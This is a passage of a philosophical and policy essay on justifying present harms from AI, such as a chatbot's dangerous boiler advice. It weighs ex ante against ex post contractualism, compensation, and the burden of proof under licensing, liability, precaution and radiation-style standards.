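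Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. At that stage Jeb can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, and people accept small risks like that whenever they cycle through traffic. If a government banned flying, passengers would be certain to lose something they value. Their complaint is stronger than Jeb's, so ex ante contractualism permits the flights.

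Ex post contractualists don't know who will lose an arm, but they are almost certain that somebody will, and they give that person's complaint its full weight. Losing an arm is much worse than having to take the train, so ex post contractualism seems to forbid the flights.

The two versions disagree about the chatbot in the same way. The ex ante version permits it because, before the outcome is known, the risk costs each tenant the equivalent of $5 (a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million), while withdrawing the chatbot would cost each user $10. The ex post version forbids it because the foreseeable outcome includes brain damage, which is far worse than an hour of paperwork.

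### Why neither verdict is comfortable

If the ex post version forbids flying, it also forbids most of what people do. Driving, building bridges and delivering parcels all eventually kill or seriously injure someone, usually in exchange for much smaller benefits to everyone else.

The ex post version's verdict on vaccines is even harder to accept. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes a case by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise does nothing, so about 1,000 children die. A dead child has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so the ex post version requires the vaccine that disables a million children.

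Yet any parent thinking only of their own child would choose the riskier vaccine. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The riskier vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the other. If it is the best choice for each child, it is hard to see who could object beforehand. Rüger rejects the ex ante version but admits he finds this argument very seductive.

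The argument works because every child gains from the gamble. Someone could accept the riskier vaccine and still object to the flights and the chatbot, because Jeb and the tenants gain nothing from the risks they bear.

The ex ante version also has problem cases. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagined a village where 100 labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, which one of them is certain to hit. Only you can remove it, but doing so would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Because each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured, each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and the ex ante version permits you to leave the mine there. This seems wrong, because you know that the mine will injure someone and you could easily prevent it.

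Rüger also objects that the ex ante verdict can depend on how many people are involved, which contractualism was supposed to rule out. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate opaque boxes and will either kill one or disfigure the other 25. Nobody knows who is in which box. If disfigurement reduces a life's value from 10 to 9.5, each hostage has better prospects if the villain kills one person, so the ex ante version implies that we should let him do it. With only 20 hostages, the same calculation implies that we should save that person.

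The chatbot case is similar. Suppose the same 20 injuries occur among 2 million tenants instead of 20 million. The risk now costs each tenant the equivalent of $50, more than any user gains, so the ex ante version forbids the chatbot. A developer could make its product permissible just by exposing more people to a smaller risk each, even if it injured just as many people.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

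It also matters whether Jeb is compensated afterwards. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of Jeb's arm, and compares two ways of compensating the people under the flight paths. In one, each injured person receives $500,000 and nobody else receives anything. In the other, everyone under a flight path receives 50 cents, and the injured receive nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million, and each has an expected value of 50 cents for every person at risk.

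It would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents settled the matter. But an ex ante contractualist who assumes that people simply want the highest expected payment has no reason to prefer the scheme that pays Jeb $500,000. If the flat payment rose to $1, everyone would have a reason to prefer the flat payment. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

Ex ante contractualists could answer that we have a general duty to help people who are badly hurt. Endörfer thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If the duty only requires us to drive Jeb to hospital, their view is still callous when we could easily do more. If it requires us to make up his whole loss, ex post contractualists can rely on it too and no longer have to forbid flying, so the ex ante version would lose its main advantage.

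A better answer is that most people are cautious and would rather have insurance than a small payment. Endörfer replies that a slightly larger flat payment would persuade them. He mentions $10,000 as a sum that a normally cautious person might accept, but paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. A few dollars each would probably be enough for most of them, so his reply still works against the average person, though less well against someone unusually cautious. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that contractualists have to take such differences into account, because some people could reasonably reject a level of risk that others would accept.

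Compensation helps the ex post version more. If Jeb receives enough to be no worse off than he would have been without the accident, his complaint is weaker than the one passengers would have if a government grounded their flights. The flights are therefore permissible. By the same reasoning, the chatbot becomes permissible if the developer pays each injured tenant $5 million, which it could fund by charging each user $1 a year. On this view, the activity is permissible partly because the developer pays, so a developer that hasn't arranged to pay has not yet justified the risk.

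This solution has limits, and Endörfer describes three.

- Payment can't justify every kind of conduct. A man who points a revolver at strangers' legs and pulls the trigger acts wrongly even if he pays for every injury in full.
- Compensation may cost too much. The people who have to pay can then reject the arrangement themselves, and the activity has to stop.
- Nothing compensates a person for her own death.

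If some of the 20 tenants died, the ex post version would again forbid the chatbot, unless the chatbot also prevented comparable harms. Endörfer's example is an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights. If this kills one pedestrian and saves two patients, contractualists can decide by counting lives, because each person stands to lose the same thing. They could likewise defend a chatbot that killed 20 people but saved 200 by spotting the signs of a stroke. This defence would not be available for a chatbot that only saved time, however many hours it saved. Developers would therefore make a stronger case by showing that their products prevent serious harm than by counting satisfied users.

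Endörfer gives full weight only to harms whose expected number of victims is about one or more, so that the theory does not ban every remote risk. If the risks are independent, a harm at that threshold still has a 37% chance of having no victims. Steuwer doubts that any such threshold makes a moral difference. A coin toss that would hurt one of two people is not much easier to justify if the coin might also land on its edge and hurt neither.

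In practice, a company can pay only the victims it can identify, and for harms like the extra lung cancers in Hansson's example, it can't identify any. The best it can do then is make a small payment to everyone exposed, which looks much less callous here than it did in Jeb's case.

### Does it matter whether there is a victim?

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) asks whether contractualists should treat two risks alike whenever the expected number of deaths is the same. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way, the chance you kill someone is one in six.

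Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. Contractualism requires you to be able to justify your actions to real people. The person facing the revolver certainly exists, whereas the box may be empty. If you fire the revolver to spare someone who might be in the box, and the box is empty, you have endangered a real person for no one's benefit. If you destroy the box, you can justify your choice whether or not someone was inside.

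Suppose the box has a one-in-six chance of containing 100 people. Zameska's reasoning seems to require destroying it rather than exposing one person to a one-in-six risk of death. Zameska concedes that this is extremely implausible, but attributes it to contractualism's general rule against adding up complaints. Zameska also accepts that some readers may see it as a reason to reject contractualism.

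The argument does little to help the chatbot's developer, though it would help a company whose product might never hurt anyone. With 20 expected victims among 20 million living tenants, the chatbot will almost certainly harm someone.

Steuwer uses a related problem to defend the ex ante side. He describes three ways of exposing 40 million Californians to the same risk:

- a giant roulette wheel is certain to kill exactly one of them;
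- 40 million guns each have a one-in-40-million chance of firing, which makes it 63% likely that at least one person dies;
- a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing everyone.

The expected number of deaths is one in each case. Ex post contractualists want to treat the cases alike, but with the gas, even the person who fares worst has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying. To match the complaint against the wheel, they would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints. But if complaints can be added up, it is hard to see why the football fans can't add up theirs and leave Jones on the floor. Ex post contractualists who refuse to add them up end up undervaluing unidentified victims, which is what they accuse the ex ante side of doing.

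Steuwer's version of ex ante contractualism avoids some of the view's worst results. He argues that a justification must address a particular person, though we needn't know her name. If a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic condition, that person has a full-strength complaint because she is already certain to die. But if a roulette wheel will pick the victim, then before it spins "the Californian who will die" doesn't refer to anyone in particular, so each person has only a small complaint. If it is already settled who will work where in the minefield, Steuwer's version favours the labourer who will hit the mine.

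This is the ex ante side's best reply, and it would sometimes help the tenants. Suppose the chatbot always gives the same dangerous answer about one model of boiler, and their landlords are sure to ask about it. Those tenants already face a danger that their neighbours do not, and the developer could find the fault by testing. But if the errors are truly random, the tenants have only small complaints beforehand, and the callousness objection still applies.

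Suikkanen proposes a compromise that lets people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they had to live with. This can favour the riskier vaccine, since a general policy of choosing the other one would expose everyone to a high risk of paralysis. But he leaves open how much weight risks should have, so the view can support almost any verdict on such cases. It also doesn't help the chatbot's developer justify the harm, because users face no serious risk if they have to do their own paperwork.

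Frick himself accepts that contractualism can't settle every case alone. Suppose a mine owner can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety, which would reduce the risk of death for 1,000 other miners from 3% to 1%. The ex ante version, strictly applied, favours the rescue, even though we would expect 20 more of the other miners to die as a result. Frick thinks this goes too far and that contractualists also need principles about the overall loss of life. Rüger replies that if contractualists can call on other principles whenever their theory gives the wrong answer, the theory has little value. Frick's concession also supports Fried's suspicion that even opponents of cost-benefit analysis eventually have to add up gains and losses across people.

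### Benefits to future people

AI companies often defend their work by citing future benefits, such as cures for diseases. Suppose the chatbot's developer says its profits are paying for a model that will design a drug and save thousands of lives in the 2040s.

If we add up benefits and harms, a large enough future benefit can outweigh almost any present harm. This is a reason to be careful, because developers can easily promise larger benefits. The Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires that those who gain could compensate those who lose, is awkward to apply here because people in the 2040s can't send money back to today's tenants. However, a government could borrow to compensate the tenants and have future taxpayers repay the debt. Under Hansson's rule, the drug counts in favour of exposing a tenant to risk only if she is likely to benefit from it herself.

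Contractualists also face the non-identity problem. Small changes in people's lives affect when they have children and therefore which children they have. If AI changes daily life enough, a patient in 2070 might never have been born had development gone more slowly. That makes it hard to say that slower development would have been worse for her.

Zameska's argument excludes only people who will never exist, so it does not favour the tenants over future patients merely because the tenants exist now. Somebody will almost certainly have dementia in 2070, even though we can't say who. We don't know whether this developer's model will help that person. So there is a good case for taking the future patient's illness as seriously as the tenant's injury, while being sceptical of the developer's forecast.

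A more basic problem is that the harm usually contributes nothing to the benefit. Bad advice about boilers doesn't help anyone design a drug. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. By that standard, a future cure could justify only the harms that the developer could not avoid while developing it. The developer may say that it needs the chatbot's profits to fund the research. But if the drug will be as valuable as the developer says, investors should be willing to cover $100 million a year for the tenants.

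Future patients also have a claim, because some of them may die if a new drug comes late. But most people think that injuring someone needs more justification than failing to help someone. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy man for his organs, even to save five patients who would otherwise die.

### Harm that nobody intended

The chatbot's developer did not want anyone to breathe carbon monoxide. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means to an end.

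The doctrine explains why many people would accept Frick's riskier vaccine but reject a policy, discussed by Suikkanen, of picking a few people at random and forcing them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Either policy could be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will lose out. But the experimenters need to use the people they harm, while the doctors giving the vaccine would be delighted if it worked for every child.

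Frick explains the difference without relying on intentions. He thinks every step of a policy must be justifiable to each person when that step is taken, and nobody could justify the experiment to the unwilling person on the table. So once the chatbot's developer learns that a particular landlord has followed the dangerous advice, it has to warn the tenant, because she is no longer just one of 20 million people with a tiny risk.

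Present harms from AI differ in whether they are intended or are side effects. Chatbot errors are side effects. Police who scan a crowd intend to scan people, but not to stop the wrong ones. A man who makes a sexual deepfake intends to make it, but the company whose image generator he uses may only foresee that someone will use it that way. Lost jobs are harder to classify. If a company sells software to replace call-centre staff, its customers save money by no longer paying those workers, so the job losses look more like a means than a side effect. Even so, Mill would have said that this kind of competition wrongs nobody.

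Some philosophers doubt that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that they mostly matter to how we judge the person who acts. Even if the doctrine of double effect is correct, its traditional form requires a sufficiently serious reason for causing a harmful side effect. The developer still has to show that saving each user an hour of paperwork is a good enough reason to cause the harm.

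The developer's position also changes over time. In the chatbot's first year, the developer might truthfully offer the excuse that nobody foresaw the injuries. If it then records 20 injuries a year and carries on unchanged, it no longer has that excuse and needs a justification.

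## Should developers carry the burden of proof, and when?

The developer in the boiler example may have a good answer to the injured tenants, but it could take years to give one. Under the third premise of the justification argument, the developer is not allowed to expand the harmful activity in the meantime. The premise therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, who have to supply the evidence and cannot expand if it is missing or unclear.

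In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person has the burden of proof. A tenant who says a chatbot's advice caused her brain damage must prove that it did and that the developer was careless, and the developer can keep gaining users while she tries. With a new medicine, the manufacturer has the burden. If the evidence is clear, both arrangements should eventually lead to the same decision. They differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it is for AI's effects on elections and junior hiring.

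### A licence before release

In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale make a detailed proposal for placing the burden of proof on AI companies, which they call "unlawfulness by default". A company would first assess the risks of its own system. If the risks were high, the system would be unlawful until a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, approved it.

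*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes that a company show that a high-risk system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before selling it. For software that ranks job applicants, this would mean roughly that outsiders can't tamper with it, that it doesn't mark women down, that its rankings predict who will do the job well, that it uses only information relevant to the job, and that applicants can have its mistakes corrected. The company would publish its justification, or at least a summary, so that a rejected applicant could use it to contest the decision or sue. Licence fees would help pay for the regulator, and audits and renewals would catch companies that dropped their standards after getting a licence.

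The licence would cover particular uses. Researchers found that people who later searched the web for information about Parkinson's disease had slight tremors in their mouse movements that only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a health care provider use this finding to offer patients an early diagnosis, but would forbid companies from using it to discriminate against them.

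They admit that regulators could not check every system at once, so the duty could begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example once a system is used by, or affects, more than a million people. This is practical, but it gives up much of the proposal's point, because a system that has reached a million people has already been released and its developer would be justifying it afterwards. They also mention that regulators might treat older systems as already licensed. That would exempt many of the systems doing present harm, which the justification argument is about.

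Licensing may also conflict with free speech, especially in the United States. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to a parade permit, but that normally controls when and where people march, regardless of their message. A regulator that licensed chatbots for accuracy would have to judge what they told people, including about politics. The comparison works better for software that ranks applicants or recognises faces.

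### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Many proposals for regulating AI would require companies to explain their systems' decisions. Malgieri and Pasquale think this is not enough. An explanation describes what led to a decision, while a justification proves that the decision was right by some outside standard.

Suppose a program rejects a job applicant because of a two-year gap in her employment. The gap may fully explain the decision without justifying it. If she spent those two years looking after a baby, she can ask why the employer should be allowed to count the gap against her. To justify the decision, the employer would have to show that such gaps predict poor work and that counting them doesn't unlawfully disadvantage women.

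A company may also be able to justify a system it can't fully explain. Tests on thousands of past applicants could show that the system ranks people accurately and treats men and women fairly, even if no engineer can say why it ranked one applicant below another. This makes the demand for justification more realistic for modern AI systems. Malgieri and Pasquale still want companies to explain what they can, because people need some account of a decision to challenge it.

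They take their standards mainly from European data protection law, such as fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. A system could meet all of these standards and still hurt someone. If a regulator licensed the chatbot after finding its advice very accurate, 20 tenants a year might still suffer brain damage, and the licence would not explain why they should bear that risk for other people's convenience. So a licence would provide only part of the justification the second premise requires.

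### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. At the end of March it issued an order blocking ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale thought both orders were warranted, but said that many users suffered emotional distress and similar harm as a result. Once people depend on a system, a regulator may hurt them either by allowing it or by blocking it. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators would not face this "double bind" if developers had to justify their systems first.

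The reasoning is good, but the evidence is thin. One of the cited news reports describes users whose Replika companions had suddenly begun to reject sexual advances. Those users were distressed by a change to the product, which is little evidence of how blocking it would affect them. ChatGPT was back in Italy within about a month. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training. A licence would also reduce the problem rather than remove it, because a system can pass every test and still turn out to be harmful once people rely on it. Regulators sometimes have to withdraw approved medicines for the same reason.

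Later events support Malgieri and Pasquale's broader complaint that enforcement after release is slow and weak. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled the fine in March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains. The authority fined Luka about €5 million more than two years after the order against Replika, according to Pollina's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

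### Making developers pay afterwards

Courts could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, which would give developers a reason to prevent it. Under negligence law, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

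Suppose the developer in the boiler example could add a filter that recognises questions about gas and tells the landlord to call an engineer. The filter would cost $30 million a year and prevent ten of the 20 injuries. At $5 million per injury, that would save $50 million, so a developer that leaves the filter out is negligent. The formula does not require the developer to have engineers review the remaining answers as well, because that would cost another $40 million and prevent five more injuries, worth $25 million.

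Even with the filter, ten tenants a year would suffer brain damage. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had installed the filter would owe them nothing because it had taken reasonable care, but under strict liability it would have to pay all ten. The ex post contractualist permits the chatbot only if the developer compensates the people the chatbot injures, so of these two rules, only strict liability would satisfy her.

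Liability has advantages over licensing. Courts can look at what happened, while a regulator has to predict it, and harmless products don't have to wait for approval. But liability works only if victims can sue successfully. If only half of the injured tenants could prove the chatbot's role, the filter would save the developer $25 million in compensation but cost it $30 million, even under strict liability, so it would be cheaper to let the injuries happen. For harms like the extra lung cancers in Hansson's example, almost nobody could sue. Malgieri and Pasquale add that companies can treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that some wrongs are too serious for money to repair.

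The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks, and that safety rules work better when companies can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. AI often fits both cases, because developers usually know far more than regulators about their systems, and many of the people harmed can't trace the harm to a developer.

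It can also be hard to decide whom to sue. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who is wary of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that built a product with it. Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that money was available for victims, but he doubts that insurers could price risks with so little history.

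The policy analyst Adam Thierer defended acting later more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that the law should let people experiment with new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He thought that people learn by trial and error, and that a government that bases policy on worst-case scenarios will lose the greatest benefits of new technology.

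Thierer's rule also imposes a burden of proof, but on whoever wants to restrict the technology. This is sensible when errors are small, visible and easy to correct. If a chatbot gets a football result wrong, its embarrassed developer can fix it. The rule is less sensible for sexual deepfakes, because the woman in the picture can't get every copy deleted, even if the developer learns from its mistake.

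### Can precaution forbid everything?

The case for proof before release often appeals to the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, quotes both kinds. The 1992 Rio Declaration said that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The later Wingspread statement is stronger because it gives the burden of proof to "the proponent of the activity", whereas the Rio wording doesn't assign it to anyone.

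The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the principle "hopelessly vague" and, in its strong form, incoherent. Suppose a regulator holds back the chatbot because of its advice about boilers, but the chatbot would also have warned some people that they were having a stroke. A rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm forbids both releasing the chatbot, which threatens the tenants, and withholding it, which threatens the stroke patients. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the losses a new technology may bring more readily than the benefits they would lose by restricting it.

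This is a decisive objection to a rule that counts only the harm from acting. But under a licensing rule, the regulator can count the harm from not acting as well, and still make the developer supply the evidence. The developer is a good choice because it can usually get the evidence more easily than anyone else. In the South Wales case, for example, the manufacturer knew which faces it had trained the software on, and the police did not. However, a developer will be tempted to submit only favourable results, so someone independent would need to run or check the tests.

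Another common complaint is that precaution is unscientific because it allows governments to act before a danger has been proved. Hansson replies that this confuses two decisions. Scientists rightly demand strong evidence before accepting a claim into the textbooks, but governments have to decide when to protect people, and it would be a strange coincidence if that always required the same amount of evidence. When governments take precautions, they should use the same kinds of evidence as scientists and give each kind the same relative weight, but they can act on less of it.

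He also distinguishes two senses of "unscientific". A view can contradict science, as creationism does, or simply not be based on it, like a judgement about a painting. Precaution and the rule that we must wait for proof are both unscientific only in the second sense, because no experiment can determine how much evidence we should have before we act.

Hansson's reply is convincing but doesn't fully answer Sunstein. If weak evidence that a chatbot injures tenants is enough to justify action, then weak evidence that it saves stroke patients should count too. To weigh the harm against the benefit, we need to know how likely and how large each effect is.

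### How much proof is enough?

Suppose a system will do net harm H with probability *p*, and otherwise net good B. If we only care about the expected result, we should withhold it when

*p*H > (1 − *p*)B, or equivalently *p* > B / (B + H).

To meet the burden of proof, the developer then has to show that the probability of harm is below a threshold of B / (B + H), where B is the size of the possible benefit and H is the size of the possible harm. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the developer only has to show that the system is more likely to do good than harm. If the harm would be 19 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 5%.

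Suppose an ambulance service is considering a program that decides which callers get an ambulance first. If it works, it will save 100 lives a year for the next ten years, or 1,000 in all. If it has a hidden fault, it will cause 300 extra deaths a year. Based on the evidence, the probability of a fault is 40%.

If the service would notice the fault after a year and go back to its old system, the harm would be 300 deaths. The threshold is 1,000 / 1,300, or about 77%, so 40% is low enough and the service should use the program. But if it has dismissed its experienced dispatchers and can't go back for ten years, the harm would be 3,000 deaths and the threshold falls to 25%, so it should not use the program. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the developer has to prove much more when the switch is hard to reverse.

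People won't withdraw a system if they don't know it is hurting anyone, so a harm that nobody can detect is as hard to correct as one that nobody can undo. This supports a stricter burden of proof for AI's effects on public trust, which are hard to detect, than for wrong answers about football. It also suggests that a developer could face a lighter burden if it monitors its system closely and keeps the previous system available.

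The formula compares using the program now with never using it, but the service could also test it first. Suppose a year of testing would reveal any fault without putting callers at risk. The table shows the expected number of lives saved over ten years, compared with keeping the old system.

| Choice | Fault reversible after a year | Fault irreversible for ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use it now | 480 | −600 |
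| Test it for a year first | 540 | 540 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |

Testing is the best choice in both cases, but it makes far more difference when the harm is irreversible. But if the probability of a fault were 20% and the harm were reversible, using the program immediately would save 740 lives, compared with 720 if it were tested for a year first. Real tests are also less reliable than this one, which makes waiting less valuable.

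Hansson would object that this calculation ignores who imposes the risk and whether the people exposed have agreed to it. The formula can include some of this, though it can't show whether anyone asked the callers for their consent. If we think that killing a caller through a faulty program is twice as bad as failing to save one, we can double H, which lowers the threshold in the irreversible case from 25% to about 14%.

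Nobody knows *p* for most new AI systems. If experts' estimates for the ambulance program ranged from 10% to 60%, the service could not use the formula to decide what to do in the irreversible case. Who has the burden of proof matters most in cases like this. If the developer has it, the service should wait until better evidence brings the estimates below 25%, but if the critics have it, the service can go ahead.

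### Does "beyond a reasonable doubt" amount to a ban?

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called on developers to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A common objection is that nobody knows how to prove this about a model that can answer almost any question, so the requirement would in practice be a ban. On this view, if regulators did approve a model, it might be because a large company had submitted thousands of pages of paperwork or had proved something narrow, such as that the model never produces a certain insult.

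The objection holds against a demand for proof that a system will never hurt anyone, since no car or medicine could meet that demand. But "beyond a reasonable doubt" doesn't require certainty, and courts convict people by that standard every day. If we take it to mean 95% confidence that the system does more good than harm, it is the right standard when the possible harm is about 19 times the possible benefit.

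That could be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it isn't true of the ambulance program, whose worst outcome is only three times as large as its benefit. Suppose further tests reduced the probability of an irreversible fault to 10%. The program would then save 600 lives on average, but a regulator who insisted on 95% confidence would refuse it. The standard therefore suits the catastrophes that worried many of the letter's supporters better than it suits most present harms.

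Malgieri and Pasquale avoid this problem by asking for proof of particular qualities, such as accuracy, that a regulator can test. But they don't say how accurate a system has to be, and they admit that the grounds for refusing a licence need more work. Until someone chooses a standard, the proposal could be almost anything from a formality to a ban. For example, a regulator could refuse every chatbot in the broadcasters' news test because so many answers had significant problems, or approve them all because people who used ordinary search links instead might be no better informed.

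In 2026, the United States came close to licensing AI models without a published standard for approval. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary review of advanced models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Developers can't meet a burden of proof without knowing what they must prove. Without a published standard, officials can also favour some companies over others. The International Center for Law & Economics'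 *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that even a voluntary review could come to favour established firms.

If no developer can meet a fair standard, a ban may be the right result. But people who want a ban for that reason should say so and defend the standard, including the loss to people the system would have helped.

### From one product to the next

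Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would govern when a company may sell a system. The company could still train its next model while waiting for a licence, even if the regulator had refused to license its previous model. The justification argument requires a stronger rule, under which harm from one product can delay the development of another.

Drug regulators usually judge medicines one at a time, while bank regulators supervise the whole firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the largest AI developers are more like banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Similarly, if an AI developer uses a faulty model to build new models or protect its computers, the fault can spread to everything the developer makes. They suggest that the rules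 might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI.

This is a good argument for looking beyond single products, but Ball and Ramakrishnan designed it for the new risks of the most advanced systems. They don't discuss how to regulate facial recognition, they point out that identity fraud is already illegal, and they leave open what the rules should require. Their argument would allow a regulator to ask about a developer's record before the developer trained a new model, but it doesn't show that an unanswered complaint about an old model should stop the training.

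Two American regulators have imposed something close to the third premise on individual companies. In 2018, after widespread abuses of customers at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its management and controls (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank could keep serving its customers. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit more than seven years later, after an outside review of the improvements.

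In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, said it would not let Boeing expand MAX production until it was satisfied that the company had fixed its quality problems. In October 2025, the agency raised the production limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42 (Associated Press, 2025).

These cases show that a government can stop a company from expanding because of harm it has already done, without closing it down. But both regulators wanted the company to fix the cause of the harm, rather than show that the harm had been permissible. Each limit applied only to the company at fault, so neither case supports stopping a developer with a clean record. The limits were also closer to restrictions on wider deployment than on further development. Boeing could still have designed a new aircraft, and the equivalent limit for a chatbot would be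 a cap on the number of users.

The burden of proof can reasonably extend to a developer's next model when that model is likely to have the same fault as the current one. Suppose a company released an image generator without checking whether people could use it to undress children in photographs. If the company still doesn't check for this, its next image generator will probably cause the same harm, and a regulator has good reason to block its release. The regulator would have reason to stop the training only if checks at release would come too late.

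Action against a deployed product affects later development most directly when the wrong is in how the model was trained. The order to OpenAI concerned a product already in use, but the company's new form for users in Italy and elsewhere in Europe also restricted the data it could use for later models. Pollina reports that the Italian authority also opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained Replika's language model.

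Some newer proposals would place a burden directly on development. One would require companies to evaluate a model before using it to build its successor. Lorica considers this practical in principle but asks who would decide whether the model was safe enough. Another would make companies offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Lorica doubts this would help, because a model that behaves well with the public might still be dangerous with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

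## What standards of justification do other industries use?

Malgieri and Pasquale would make AI companies prove their case to a regulator, but they say little about how strong the case must be. Regulators of radiation, workplaces and medicines have dealt with that question for decades. Their rules differ in what a company has to show and in what happens when the evidence changes.

### Radiation: more good than harm

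The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity founded in 1928, and nearly all national radiation rules follow its advice. Its 2007 recommendations contain three principles.

1. Justification: any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
2. Optimisation: once a practice is justified, its operators should keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking account of economic and social factors.
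3. Dose limits: nobody's total dose from regulated sources should exceed a fixed ceiling. Patients are an exception, because a ceiling could stop them getting treatment they need.

Regulators measure radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects the likely biological harm. Suppose a new reactor would give its nearest neighbours 0.2 mSv a year. The government first decides whether the reactor would do society more good than harm. If it would, and a cheap filter could halve the dose, the operator has to fit one, even though 0.2 mSv is already below the British legal limit of 1 mSv a year for members of the public. If the neighbours already receive 0.9 mSv a year from other plants, the new reactor would take them over the limit, so the operator has to cut the dose however useful the reactor is.

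The ICRP's test of justification is lenient because the net benefit only has to be positive, so a practice can pass even if a better alternative exists. The benefit must go to society as a whole and "not necessarily to each individual". This is close to the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a chatbot can pass even if the tenants it harms get no compensation. The dose limit makes this leniency easier to accept because it caps the risk to any one person, however much everyone else gains. The ICRP puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per 1,000 mSv, so a year at the public limit adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying of cancer. A year at the British limit for radiation workers, 20 mSv, adds about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

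Some uses fail without any weighing. Barring exceptional circumstances, the ICRP considers it unjustified to add radioactive substances to food, cosmetics, toys or jewellery.

The ICRP has also had to decide what counts as one activity, which is the problem with the fourth premise of the justification argument. It warns against splitting up a source of radiation to avoid protecting people from it, and against lumping sources together to exaggerate the need for protection. It treats waste as part of the practice that produces it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's developer would have to count the harm done by its data centres, but not the harm done by another company's face-recognition cameras.

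### How Britain justified a reactor

*The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* prohibit anyone in Britain from carrying out a new class of practice involving radiation until the government has found it justified. The rule applies to a whole class, such as one reactor design, rather than to each reactor. The UK government's guidance on the regulations (2019) makes the applicant responsible for supplying enough information. It also requires the deciding minister to be separate from anyone promoting the practice, so the environment secretary now decides on reactors instead of the energy secretary.

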